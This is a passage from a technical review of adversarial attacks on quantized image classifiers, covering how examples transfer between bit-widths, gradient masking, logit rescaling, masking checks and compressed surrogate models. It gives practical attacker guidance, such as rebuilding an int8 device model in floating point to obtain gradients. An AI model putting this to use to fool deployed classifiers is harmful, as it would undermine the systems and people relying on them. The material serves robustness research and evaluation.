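Shrestha and Großmann's Carlini-Wagner examples fooled the source every time but rarely fooled other networks. They set the margin κ to 5 and report that higher values made most images unrecognizable. However, *TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020), a study of what makes adversarial examples transfer, used κ = 30 on CIFAR-10 networks, and the average change for ResNet18 was at most 0.99, well below the length of a common FGSM step. *TREND* ran the attack for 100 iterations, while Shrestha and Großmann stopped at 25, which may have been too few to find small changes with a large margin.

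The Boundary attack also transferred poorly. Its examples end up close to the source model's decision boundary, which is enough to explain why they fail on other models. Shrestha and Großmann suggest that the attack perturbs in the wrong direction, because it starts from a random image and moves towards the original. But a target model only receives the finished image, so the attack's route to it can't affect transfer.

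For JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels, they argue that the pixels that matter to one network matter less to a network with different rounding levels. That can happen, but JSMA kept 61% of its effect when Costa and Pinto tested it on an int8 copy of a CIFAR-10 network, made without retraining. Differences between separately trained networks could explain why JSMA did worse here.

Universal perturbations transferred better than FGSM examples, but they were allowed to be twice as large (0.1 instead of 0.05). Shrestha and Großmann justify the larger limit by showing that universal perturbations leave images recognizable at sizes where FGSM does not. Averaged over all targets, universal perturbations from the 1-bit ResNet20 transferred best and those from the full-precision one transferred worst. This is the reverse of what Bernhard and colleagues found for their binarized source, so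 one-bit networks are not always bad sources.

They also tried the examples on networks of other sizes and designs. The sources were versions of ResNet20 (269,000 weights) and ResNet32 (464,000). The targets were versions of ResNet44 (658,000) and, for the ResNet20 examples, an 11-layer convolutional network (4.5 million). The source bit-widths whose examples transferred best between versions of ResNet20 also tended to work best against the other networks. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can therefore pick a source bit-width by testing examples on other versions of the source network.

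This result also suggests that transfer may have been poor because the quantized ResNet20s were not true copies of the full-precision one. A source's success seems to have depended more on how generally its examples worked than on whether the target was another version of the same network. That would be surprising if the networks were true copies, because they would share the same particular weaknesses.

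### Rounding or separate training?

The low transfer in these experiments may come from training the quantized and full-precision networks separately, rather than from rounding. Networks trained separately would share fewer weaknesses even at the same precision. Bernhard and colleagues describe training each network with rounding switched on, and do not mention starting from the full-precision weights. Shrestha and Großmann do not mention it either, and their ResNet20 schedule begins with a learning rate of 0.1, ten times the rate that Zhao's group used for fine-tuning. A network that starts at that rate would probably move far from its initial weights, even if those were the full-precision ones.

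The clean accuracies of the ResNet20s also suggest that more than precision changed:

| Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits | 12 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89.1% | 83.4% | 86.5% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 84.2% |

The 16-bit network is almost five percentage points less accurate than the full-precision one, and less accurate than the 2-bit one. Rounding to 16 bits can't explain this. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve and the quantization levels cover four standard deviations on each side of the mean, the step between levels is only 1/8,192 of a standard deviation.

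One possible reason is the way the quantizer handles activations. This study used DoReFa-Net, which rounds numbers between 0 and 1, so activations must first fit into that range at any bit-width. Ravikumar and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10. With rounded activations, accuracy was between 90.7% and 91.2% at every bit-width from 2 to 16, compared with 93.3% at full precision. With 16-bit weights and unrounded activations, it was 93.4%. Extra bits thus did not remove the loss from quantizing activations. The loss was much smaller in VGG11, where 16-bit activations lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

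A fixed loss of accuracy like this means the quantized network computes something different from the original even when its rounding is very fine. The loss could weaken transfer by itself or add to the effect of separate training. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the MNIST networks had almost the same accuracy at every bit-width (99.0% to 99.2%) and transfer between them was similar to transfer between the ResNet20s.

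To judge how much separate training matters, we need to know how well adversarial examples transfer between full-precision networks that differ only in their random initialization. Ravikumar and colleagues trained ten networks of each kind and tested all 90 source-target pairs. They counted only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack, and they limited PGD perturbations to 8/255. The table shows how many of the CIFAR-10 examples that fooled the source network also fooled the target.

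| Network and training method | PGD | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SGD | 89.9% | 3.9% | 82.9% | 5.5% |
| ResNet18, Adam | 98.2% | 3.1% | 25.1% | 3.7% |
| VGG11 with batch normalization, SGD | 83.0% | 3.4% | 86.8% | 5.3% |
| VGG11 with batch normalization, Adam | 49.1% | 1.4% | 8.5% | 1.5% |

Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that initialization does not affect transfer, meaning that their results varied little from one seed to another. But for some attacks, it still matters a lot whether the source and target networks share a seed. More than 90% of DeepFool examples failed on a second network with the same design, data and precision but a different seed.

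The low-bit results look much like transfer between separately trained networks. On Hong and colleagues' relative fooling rate, where 1 matches a direct attack, BIM examples made on the 2-bit to 4-bit networks in Bernhard and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment score between 0.62 and 0.72 against the full-precision network. Hong and colleagues got 0.66 with PGD between two separately trained ResNet50s. The design in the table above that is most like Bernhard's is VGG11 with batch normalization, where 49% or 83% of PGD examples transferred, depending on the training method.

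The FGSM results fit less well. Bernhard's 2-bit to 4-bit source models score between 0.52 and 0.57, well above the 0.17 that Hong and colleagues measured between their ResNet50s. The designs differ too much for these comparisons to be conclusive. A second full-precision network, trained like Bernhard's first but with a new random seed, would have been a proper baseline.

Experiments with closer copies show that neither quantizing to eight bits nor training with rounding is enough to prevent transfer. In Rehman and Shafique's EEG tests, PGD examples transferred almost perfectly in both directions between an original and its fine-tuned int8 copy. In Yang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, 99% of the examples made on a full-precision network also fooled an 8-bit version trained with rounding. If Shrestha and Großmann's 8-bit networks shared much less with their original, it was probably because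 of how they were trained.

Rounding probably weakens transfer at very low precision. Adversarial inputs transferred less well with Zhao's 4-bit copies, even though the copies started from the original's weights, but clipping and retraining may both have contributed to the drop.

Other researchers may be able to check the 16-bit case using the trained models and adversarial images released with a follow-up paper, *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024), which are intended to let others replicate both studies. Comparing the weights of the 16-bit and full-precision ResNet20s would show whether the two models are related. If they were trained separately, adversarial examples made on a copy of the full-precision model fine-tuned at 16 bits would show how much the separate training had reduced transfer.

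### Why one direction can work better than the other

In Bernhard and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, BIM examples transferred about equally well in both directions, as the first-order account predicts. For networks quantized to 2–4 bits, the relative fooling rate was 0.62 to 0.72 from quantized to full precision and 0.65 to 0.76 the other way. In other experiments, transfer was much better in one direction than the other, but the better direction varied.

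Such differences can occur without quantization. In Ravikumar and colleagues' tests on full-precision ResNet18s, 88.3% of Carlini-Wagner examples with κ = 30 transferred from SGD-trained networks to Adam-trained ones, but only 14.9% transferred the other way. The likely reason is that κ measures a gap in the source network's raw scores, and the change to the image needed to produce the same gap can differ greatly between networks. The average change was 0.99 on SGD-trained sources and 0.27 on Adam-trained ones. PGD examples, which have a fixed limit on the size of the change, transferred well in both directions (91.6% and 95.3%).

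A quantized network's scores may also be on a different scale from the original's. Using the same κ in both directions would then change one set of examples more than the other, so the comparison would be unfair.

Ravikumar and colleagues also trained networks on input images rounded to between one and eight bits per colour value, keeping the weights and activations at full precision. Adversarial examples transferred much more easily from a network with 2-bit inputs to other networks than in the opposite direction.

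This is probably because only the network with 2-bit inputs rounds the image. Two bits give four levels, each covering about 64 of the 255 brightness steps. A PGD change of at most 8 steps moves no more than about one value in eight to a new level, and moves that value much further than the attacker intended. When the examples go the other way, the full-precision network receives the attacker's change unaltered. Ordinary int8 networks take 8-bit images, so this asymmetry should hardly affect them.

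For networks with rounded weights or activations, the same study found no general pattern. The best sources and targets varied with the dataset and the network's design, so Ravikumar and colleagues give no general advice to attackers or developers.

Matachana and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry with universal perturbations. They trained ResNet-18s with weights and activations rounded to two, three or four bits, keeping the first and last layers at eight bits. On CIFAR-10, perturbations made on the full-precision network, or on copies pruned after training, made the quantized networks misclassify at least 67% of images. Perturbations made on the quantized networks had a limited effect on the full-precision and pruned ones.

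However, the perturbations made on the quantized networks were weak even against those networks, causing errors on only about 54% to 63% of images. Perturbations made on the full-precision network caused more errors in the quantized networks than their own did. Matachana and colleagues take this as a sign of gradient masking. If they are right, transfer to the full-precision network was limited mostly because the attack on the quantized networks was poor, and a better attack on the same networks might transfer well.

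On clean images, the full-precision network has an error rate of about 6% and the quantized ones 7% to 10%, a difference too small to explain the asymmetry. Quantization made little difference to the results on SVHN, so the asymmetry may depend on the dataset.

### An int8 copy rounded after training

The int8 models that firms commonly ship are usually much closer to their originals than the low-bit networks in these experiments. In the bell-curve example, the eight-bit step is 1/32 of a standard deviation, which gives a typical rounding error of about 0.9% of a standard deviation and a cosine above 0.9999 between the layer's original and rounded weights. At four bits, the typical error is about 14% of a standard deviation and the cosine is about 0.99. Weights from separate training runs have no such similarity.

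Rehman and Shafique's EEG tests measure transfer from int8 to full precision most directly. PGD examples made on an int8 copy, rounded without retraining, were almost as effective on the original as a direct attack, but the same may not hold for large image classifiers. Zhao's results above eight bits also suggest strong transfer, though those copies were retrained and used a different number format.

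For int8 image classifiers, part of the case for transfer is inferred from attacks in the other direction. AutoAttack examples that Costa and Pinto made on full-precision networks kept 96% to 99% of their effect on int8 copies, depending on the dataset. Gradient alignment between two models is the same in both directions, and the copies were almost as accurate as the originals, so a fixed-budget attack should transfer about as well from copy to original if the attacker can get useful gradients from the copy.

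An attacker can convert the int8 model back to floating point and leave out the rounding of activations, which gives an ordinary network with exact gradients. This network may be closer to the original than the int8 model is, because it lacks the errors from rounding activations.

The conversion can't recover information that quantization destroyed, so it would not help with a copy like Krishnamoorthi's MobileNet, which had 0.1% accuracy. An attacker can check for this loss by testing the converted model on ordinary images. Very low accuracy strongly suggests that the copy will be a poor source of adversarial inputs, though high accuracy doesn't prove that the two models share every weakness.

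Minimum-distance attacks would probably be as unreliable in this direction as they were from full precision to int8. An attacker could gain some margin by using the full budget in PGD or raising κ in Carlini-Wagner, but this would change the image more.

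## When do a quantized network's gradients mislead?

A quantized network's gradients mislead an attacker mainly when the network rounds its activations and the attacker estimates the gradient from very small changes to the image, or when the network's raw scores are so large that its loss barely responds to the image. Either way, the attack fails even though adversarial examples exist close by, which is called gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) contrasts masking with real robustness, in which the decision boundary lies farther from the image. Under masking, the boundary is as close as before, but the gradient points in an unhelpful direction.

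Masking can also occur in full-precision networks. Gomes tested a full-precision CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples with a limit of 16/255. It correctly classified 71% of clean images and 88.5% of FGSM examples at that limit, but none of the PGD examples.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) sorts misleading gradients into three kinds, following Athalye and colleagues. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because a step has no derivative. Stochastic gradients change at random from one run to the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to use. Quantized networks can have all three problems.

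### What rounding does to a gradient

Rounding a value x to the nearest multiple of a step s gives

Q(x) = s · round(x / s)

Q(x) is constant between jumps, so its derivative is zero there, and at the jumps the derivative does not exist. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive layers, so if every path through the network passes through a rounded activation, the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. Rounded weights do not have this effect, because they are constants when the attacker differentiates with respect to the image.

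The straight-through estimator keeps the rounded value when computing the output but uses a derivative of 1 when computing the gradient. Lin and colleagues write it as

y = x + stop_gradient[Q(x) − x]

The software treats the bracket as a constant, so y equals Q(x) but has the derivative of x. For one-bit values, Bernhard and colleagues use a version that sets the derivative to 1 where x is between −1 and 1, and to 0 elsewhere.

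This substitute can be badly wrong over short distances. Suppose a score is 2 · round(0.4x) − round(x), with rounding to whole numbers. The estimator gives a slope of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so raising x should lower the score. But raising x from 1.2 to 1.3 takes 0.4x from 0.48 to 0.52, which rounds up to 1, while round(x) stays at 1, so the score rises from −1 to +1. The estimator is more accurate over longer distances. As x goes from 0 to 10, the score falls from 0 to −2, which matches the slope. The estimator should therefore work best for attacks whose changes cross many rounding steps, which is easier at eight bits than at one or two.

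An attacker without access to the gradient can estimate it by finite differences, as ZOO does:

slope ≈ (g(x + h) − g(x − h)) / 2h

Here g is the quantity the attacker wants to change and h is a small constant. If g rounds x to the nearest 0.1 and h is 0.0001, the two test points round to the same value 99.8% of the time, and the estimate is zero. In the other 0.2% of cases they round to values 0.1 apart, and the estimate is 0.1 / 0.0002 = 500. The estimates average 1, which is the right overall slope, but every individual estimate is far from 1. With h = 0.05, the rounded values are always 0.1 apart, so the estimate is always 1.

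In a real network, changing one pixel affects many rounded activations at once, so the estimates vary more. But a very small h still causes the same two errors, which Bernhard and colleagues use to explain why ZOO fails on networks with rounded activations.

### Binarized networks that looked robust

In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) proposed robustness to some attacks as a third benefit of very low precision, after lower memory use and faster computation. They trained small convolutional networks with 64, 128 or 256 first-layer filters on MNIST. That layer stayed at full precision, while the hidden layers used weights and activations of +1 or −1.

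They attacked each network directly with FGSM, using a perturbation limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also trained a small substitute network on the target's outputs, made FGSM examples on the substitute, and tried those on the target. The ranges in the table cover the three network sizes.

| MNIST network | Accuracy under direct FGSM | Accuracy under transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17–22% | 73–79% |
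| Binarized | 59–78% | 39–55% |
| Binarized, with a scaling factor | 11–16% | 51–56% |

The binarized networks looked far more robust than the full-precision ones under direct attack, but less robust under transferred attack. Transferred attacks worked better than direct ones against the binarized networks, even though an attacker who has the target's own gradients should do better than one who works from a substitute model.

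The networks in the last row also used one-bit weights and activations, but multiplied their hidden activations by a small learned factor. With this factor, the apparent robustness to FGSM disappeared, so one-bit rounding alone was not enough to stop the attack.

Galloway and colleagues themselves suspected gradient masking. The plain binarized network with 64 filters produced raw scores about four times as large as those of the full-precision and scaled networks. Scores that large push the predicted probabilities to almost exactly 0 or 1, where the gradient vanishes. They also suspected that the jumps created by rounding caused a second kind of masking, which they thought would be harder to overcome.

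In another of their experiments, the network drew one layer's weights at random each time it ran, which made its gradients stochastic. After 100 iterations of a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, the 64-filter version kept 71% accuracy, while nearly all the full-precision networks had 0%. After 1,000 iterations it kept 38%, so the attack had been far from finished at 100. Progress was slow because each step of the attack used a slightly different network. Averaging the gradient over many random draws would probably have sped it up.

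Rakin and colleagues reported in 2018 that rounding activations after a tanh function made adversarially trained networks much more robust, but Lin and colleagues found that this defence also masked gradients. They re-created the defence with a 2-bit ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared it with a full-precision network and a 2-bit network that used ReLU6, which limits activations to between 0 and 6. They generated the transferred PGD examples on a separately trained VGG-16.

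| ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under direct PGD | Accuracy under transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.5% | 50.5% | 65.6% |
| 2-bit, tanh | 81.6% | 71.0% | 61.6% |
| 2-bit, ReLU6 | 79.0% | 48.9% | 59.4% |

Only the tanh network did better under direct attack than under transferred attack. (A sentence in the paper's appendix reverses this comparison, but the table and its caption agree.) The two 2-bit networks differed in their activation function, so Lin and colleagues attribute this to tanh rather than rounding. The tanh curve flattens out for large inputs, with its slope falling from 1 at an input of 0 to about 0.01 at an input of 3. Three layers in a row at the lower slope would shrink a gradient about a millionfold.

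Lin and colleagues adopted the straight-through estimator partly to avoid the zero gradients that rounding produces. The tanh result shows that a quantized network can still mask its gradients for other reasons.

### Restoring the attack by rescaling the outputs

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, showed that one change to the attack removes much of the apparent robustness of one-bit networks. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with one-bit weights, some also with one-bit activations, and attacked them with PGD at a limit of 8/255.

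They first ran standard checks for gradient masking on ResNet-18. Adding iterations did not improve the attack. PGD examples made on a full-precision network trained on the same data fooled the one-bit networks more often than PGD run directly on them. Raising the perturbation limit gave no sign of masking, which they attribute to the random first step of their attack.

They traced the problem to the two factors in the gradient of the loss:

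gradient = (p − y) · J

Here p is the list of predicted probabilities, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and J contains the derivatives of the raw scores with respect to the pixels. When the network is almost certain of the correct answer, p is almost equal to y, so the first factor is close to zero regardless of J.

Gupta and Ajanthan multiply the network's raw scores by a positive number β before computing the probabilities. This does not change which score is highest, so every image keeps the same label. Any adversarial example that the attacker finds using the scaled scores therefore also fools the unscaled network.

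Suppose the correct class's logit is 110 higher than the only other class's. The other class's probability is then e⁻¹¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer stores zero and the gradient is exactly zero. Multiplying the logits by β = 0.02 reduces the difference to 2.2, which raises the other class's probability to about 10% and makes the gradient usable.

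FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so small entries don't weaken these attacks, but an entry of exactly zero leaves its pixel unchanged, however large the step size. Gupta and Ajanthan tried many step sizes, and none brought the one-bit networks' accuracy to zero.

They choose β in two ways. The simpler method sets β to 1 divided by the average singular value of J, measured on 100 images, so that on average J neither stretches nor shrinks a signal. It then lowers β if necessary to keep the correct class's probability no higher than 0.99. For each image, the other method searches for the β at which the gradient responds most strongly to small changes in that image. The table shows results for the simpler method.

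| CIFAR-10 network | ResNet-18: ordinary PGD | ResNet-18: rescaled PGD | VGG-16: ordinary PGD | VGG-16: rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| One-bit weights | 26.98% | 0.00% | 47.32% | 0.00% |
| One-bit weights and activations | 8.57% | 0.03% | 78.01% | 0.01% |

Rescaling also improved FGSM, reducing the accuracy under attack of the ResNet-18 with one-bit weights from 40.5% to 3.5%. Repeating ordinary PGD from 20 random starting points helped much less, leaving the same network at 17.9%.

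The repaired attack did not defeat every network. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with one-bit weights, rescaling lowered accuracy under PGD only from 41.3% to 40.8%, so that network's robustness was not due to saturated outputs.

Rescaling can strengthen an attack even when few gradient entries are zero. In the ResNet-18 with one-bit weights and activations, it cut accuracy from 8.57% to 0.03%, although hardly any entries were zero beforehand. Lowering β also gives more weight to wrong classes other than the highest-scoring one, which may have given PGD better directions. The attack here used a substitute gradient for the rounded activations, so errors in such a gradient need not prevent a nearly perfect attack, even at one bit.

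Gupta and Ajanthan found gradient masking in networks that rounded only their weights, but Bernhard and colleagues found none. The difference probably comes from how they treated the last layer. Gupta and Ajanthan's CIFAR-10 networks used one-bit weights in every layer, which can produce very large scores, while Bernhard and colleagues kept the first and last layers at full precision. Ordinary PGD succeeded completely against Gupta and Ajanthan's one-bit ImageNet networks, which also kept those two layers at full precision and had scaling factors.

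Int8 copies should mostly avoid this kind of masking because they store a scale for each layer or filter, which keeps their raw scores close in size to the original's. But if the original is overconfident, the copy usually will be too. Rescaling made attacks on even some full-precision networks stronger. FGSM left a full-precision ResNet-50 at 21.6% accuracy before rescaling and 6.1% after.

### Attacks that work from the outputs

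Gradient-free attacks can get around a misleading gradient, but some of them depend on small changes in the output, which rounding hides. The table shows the difference in the accuracy of Bernhard and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks under direct attack.

| What the network rounds | ZOO | SPSA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full precision) | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Weights only, 1 to 4 bits | 0% | 0% | 5–6% |
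| Weights and activations, 1 bit | 56% | 16% | 11% |
| Weights and activations, 2 bits | 83% | 0% | 6% |
| Weights and activations, 3 bits | 76% | 0% | 9% |
| Weights and activations, 4 bits | 73% | 0% | 5% |

ZOO fooled the full-precision networks and those with only quantized weights on every image, but it often failed when the activations were quantized too. Carlini-Wagner, which optimizes nearly the same objective but uses the straight-through estimator, succeeded on all the networks. A tester who used only ZOO would wrongly conclude that quantizing activations makes a network robust.

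SPSA also needs no gradients, but it did much better than ZOO. It shifts all the pixels at once (by 0.01 here) and averages over many random directions. This moves many activations across their jumps together, so the output changes more smoothly than when ZOO changes one pixel.

When ZOO succeeded against networks with one to three bits, its changes were smaller than Carlini-Wagner's (0.10 to 0.24 on average, compared with 0.55 to 0.78). Bernhard and colleagues take this as evidence that ZOO estimates the true gradient better where there are no jumps nearby. But ZOO's average covers only the minority of images on which it succeeded, probably those closest to the boundary, while Carlini-Wagner's covers nearly all the images. At four bits, ZOO's changes were larger than Carlini-Wagner's.

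BIM left the fully binarized network at 66% accuracy under the same limit as SPSA, so the difference must come from how the two attacks search. BIM follows the straight-through gradient of a loss based on probabilities, whereas SPSA measures changes in the raw scores. Either an inaccurate gradient or saturated probabilities could explain BIM's failure. Rescaling this network's scores and running BIM again would show which matters more.

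In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto ran five attacks directly on an int8 CIFAR-10 network that had been rounded after training, and also tried examples that the same attacks had made on the full-precision network.

| Attack | int8 accuracy, direct attack | int8 accuracy, examples from full precision |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square L∞ | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Square L2 | 67.8% | 56.3% |
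| Boundary | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 13.0% | 66.2% |

Transferred examples did more damage than direct attacks for ZOO and both versions of Square, also on the person detection and coffee datasets. Costa and Pinto attribute this to gradient masking, citing the share of zero entries in their estimated gradients, which rose from 70% at full precision to 88% at int8.

Zero gradients can explain why ZOO fails, but not why Square does, because Square does not estimate a gradient. Square probably struggles because an int8 network also rounds its outputs, which can hide whether a random patch has helped the attack. With 256 levels between 0 and 1, probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999 round to the same level, so Square would discard a patch that had made an error ten times more likely. An int16 output has 65,536 levels and would distinguish the two. Consistent with this, a direct Square L∞ attack left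 the int16 network at 16.4% accuracy, well below the 37.4% for transferred examples.

The Boundary and GeoDA attacks use only the predicted label, so coarse probabilities do not affect them. Both worked well when run directly on the int8 network. Their examples transferred poorly because of the small margin described earlier.

The Boundary attack's changes had an average length of 1.38 on the int8 network, compared with 0.19 on the full-precision network. Costa and Pinto see this as evidence that quantization moves the decision boundary farther from the images, but their AutoAttack results contradict this. AutoAttack could change each pixel value by at most 0.004, which limits the length of the whole change to about 0.22. Examples made this way on the full-precision network still left the int8 network at 9.8% accuracy, so the int8 boundary is within about 0.22 of most images. The Boundary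 attack probably stopped far from the closest adversarial example because rounding the input interfered with its small final steps.

### Checks that reveal masking

Boenisch and colleagues collect signs of healthy gradients from earlier guidelines, and Gomes gives a shorter list. Most of the checks compare two attacks, one of which should always do at least as well as the other. The table also includes random restarts, which Gupta and Ajanthan used.

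| Check | Warning sign | Why it suggests masking |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one step with many | FGSM beats PGD | PGD can correct its direction after each step |
| Add iterations | Success stops rising while many images survive | Each extra step is another chance to raise the loss |
| Raise the limit on the change | Success does not rise | A larger limit still allows every smaller change |
| Remove the limit | Some images survive | The attacker could turn every image plain grey, which removes all information about its class |
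| Try a gradient-free attack | It beats the gradient-based attack | It has less information about the network |
| Try examples from a similar model | They beat the direct attack | The direct attacker has the target's own gradients |
| Add random restarts | Success rises a lot | A useful gradient should work from most starting points |

The full-precision original is a convenient source for the transfer check on a compressed model because it is usually the most similar model available. But the check can miss gradient masking if the two models share few weaknesses. In Bernhard and colleagues' experiments, BIM examples made on the full-precision network left the fully binarized one at 64% accuracy, close to the 66% left by direct BIM. This small difference is little evidence of masking, which became obvious only when SPSA reduced accuracy to 16%.

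A network can also pass a check for masked gradients and still have them. One check is whether a multi-step attack beats a single-step one. The FGSM-trained network that Gomes tested passes, because PGD beats FGSM, but the large gap between 88.5% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD is a warning sign. Gomes therefore treats masking as a matter of degree and criticizes checklists for giving mostly yes-or-no answers.

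Other tests can help find why an attack fails on a quantized network. If rescaling the raw scores restores the attack, the outputs were saturated. If converting the network to floating point and removing the activation rounding makes the attack work, the rounding was probably the obstacle. The tester should also check how much the attack changed the inputs, because an average change of zero, as with ZOO on the int8 CIFAR-10 network, means that the attack did nothing.

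### Two wrong conclusions from a failed attack

A tester who attacks a copy with masked gradients and sees high accuracy may wrongly conclude that the device model is robust. The VGG-16 with one-bit weights and activations kept 78% accuracy under ordinary PGD, but only 0.01% after Gupta and Ajanthan rescaled its outputs. Costa and Pinto's int8 network resisted a Square attack run directly on it, but not AutoAttack examples made on the full-precision original.

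Attackers can avoid the device model's misleading gradients by making adversarial examples on the original model if it is public, rebuilding the device model in floating point, or using an attack that needs only labels. Tests of the device model's robustness should therefore include several kinds of attack and count an image as safe only if all of them fail.

The tester may make a separate mistake by trying the failed examples on the server and concluding that the server model is robust, or at least that attacks on the copy do not transfer to it. BIM examples from Bernhard and colleagues' fully binarized network barely affected the full-precision network, although BIM run directly on the full-precision network fooled it on nearly every image. Most of the transferred examples had not fooled even the binarized network.

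In a more extreme case, the full-precision network correctly classified every ZOO example made on the network with 2-bit weights and activations. (Its clean accuracy was 89%, so this test must have left out images that it already misclassified.) A direct ZOO attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. Masking only partly explains this gap, because the small margin of these ZOO examples also hinders transfer.

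Testing whether the copy helps an attacker first needs an attack that works on the copy. The tester can then count how many of the successful examples also fool the server model. Gradient masking and poor transfer can occur together. SPSA largely overcame the masking in the fully binarized network, but few of its examples fooled the full-precision network. The full-precision network was still not robust, since BIM examples from the 2-bit to 4-bit networks often fooled it.

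Gupta and Ajanthan did not report whether examples from their rescaled attack also fool full-precision networks. Testing this would show how much of the poor transfer from one-bit networks is due to gradient masking. The VGG-16 with one-bit weights and activations would be a good first test, because ordinary PGD failed on most of its images.

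## Can a compressed model be a better surrogate than the original?

A compressed model can be a better surrogate than the original when the target is a different network whose design the attacker doesn't know. Several groups have deliberately quantized or pruned a source model and fooled more unknown networks with it than with the original. Most of the gain seems to come from using many slightly different versions of the source, which compression can produce with little computation. For attacking the original model itself, a compressed copy still works less well than the original.

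### Two-bit sources

Yang and colleagues dispute that adversarial examples generally transfer poorly between bit-widths. They accept that this is true when the source and target have the same design, but attackers often don't know the target's design. They tested source models on ImageNet using MIM, an iterative FGSM that adds momentum from earlier steps, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table shows how often the examples fooled each target.

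| Source | ResNet-18, full precision | ResNet-18, 2-bit | ResNet-34, full precision | ResNet-34, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 100.0% | 85.4% | 83.3% | 78.2% |
| ResNet-18, 2-bit | 91.8% | 100.0% | 80.8% | 89.2% |
| ResNet-34, full precision | 89.7% | 80.6% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| ResNet-34, 2-bit | 91.9% | 95.3% | 87.3% | 100.0% |

As a source, the 2-bit ResNet-34 beat its full-precision original by 14.7 points against the 2-bit ResNet-18, but by only 2.2 against the full-precision ResNet-18. The 2-bit ResNet-18 beat its original by 11 points against the 2-bit ResNet-34 and trailed it by 2.5 against the full-precision ResNet-34. Yang and colleagues write that it trailed only against the full-precision target, but it also trailed against the 8-bit one (81.0% to 82.1%). Much of the advantage of a 2-bit source in this test therefore depends on the target having few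 bits too.

The same figures matter to an attacker who holds a 2-bit copy of a hidden model. Matching the target's architecture gave no advantage against the full-precision ResNet-18, where the 2-bit ResNet-18 did no better as a surrogate than the 2-bit ResNet-34. Against the full-precision ResNet-34, the 2-bit ResNet-34 did 6.5 points better than the 2-bit ResNet-18.

Training may explain why the copies had so little advantage. Examples from the full-precision ResNet-34 fooled its 8-bit version 99.2% of the time but its 5-bit version only 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than its 3-bit version (79.6%). Examples from the 2-bit version fooled the 5-bit version 98.1% of the time. Rounding error grows steadily as the number of bits falls, so it should not cause a sudden drop in transfer between 8 bits and 5. The 2-bit to 5-bit networks probably share a training history that made them differ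 from the original.

### The quantization-aware attack

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the 2-bit network to make it a better source. Its weights stay at two bits, but its activations alternate between two bits and full precision from one batch of training images to the next. One pass through the training data is enough. The attack also alternates between these two versions of the network, using each for five of its ten steps.

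They describe this as training at multiple bit-widths, but it uses only two, and only the activations switch between them. The weights don't switch because batch normalization rescales each channel using a stored mean and variance, which differ too much between 2-bit and full-precision weights for one set to work for both. The network rounds its activations after batch normalization, so switching that rounding on and off causes no conflict.

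For VGG-16, they used a simpler version without fine-tuning. It starts from a network rounded after training and switches the rounding of both weights and activations on and off during the attack.

The table compares the average success of two attacks on an ordinary full-precision source with their success on the modified source. CIM is MIM with random resizing, shifting and scaling of the image.

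| Source and attack | Seven ordinary networks | Five adversarially trained networks | Nine quantized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, MIM | 58.2% → 79.1% | 23.3% → 34.6% | 81.9% → 93.7% |
| ResNet-34, CIM | 88.9% → 93.5% | 73.8% → 82.6% | 94.1% → 97.7% |
| VGG-16, MIM | 55.5% → 60.6% | 15.3% → 19.0% | 80.5% → 86.4% |
| VGG-16, CIM | 80.9% → 84.3% | 48.5% → 54.6% | 93.5% → 95.8% |

Some of the VGG-16 averages include versions of VGG-16, which the attacks fooled almost every time, so those averages understate the gain on other networks. On CIFAR-10, with PGD at 8/255, the method raised the average success rate of attacks crafted on ResNet-56 against five ordinary networks from 42.8% to 72.3%.

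The largest average gain on ImageNet, 31.1 points against quantized networks, came from Admix, an attack that blends other images into the input, but the baseline for that gain is doubtful. Admix examples from the ordinary ResNet-34 fooled a full-precision ResNet-50 85.4% of the time but an 8-bit ResNet-50 only 55.7%. The other five attacks each lost at most 4.4 points between those two targets, so the Admix baseline may have had different settings.

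### How much of the gain is compression?

Yang and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately with MIM. Their breakdown appears to swap the labels of the two ResNets, because the figures listed for ResNet-18 match those for ResNet-34 in the main results. With the labels corrected, the averages over the seven ordinary networks are:

| Version of ResNet-34 used as the source | Average success |
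|---|---|
| Full precision | 58.2% |
| 2-bit, before the extra fine-tuning | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuned, activations never rounded | 66.4% |
| Fine-tuned, activations always rounded | 71.0% |
| Fine-tuned, alternating between the two | 79.1% |

Moving to two bits added 7.2 points, fine-tuning added another 5.6, and alternating added another 8.1. For ResNet-18, the same steps added 2.9, 3.5 and 8.5 points. Alternating, which turns one network into a small ensemble, added the most for both networks.

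Yang and colleagues compared their method with three ordinary ensembles of the full-precision and 2-bit ResNet-34s, which averaged the models' raw scores, averaged their probabilities, or picked one model at random at each step. Their method did better on every target except ResNet-50, where averaging the raw scores was slightly ahead.

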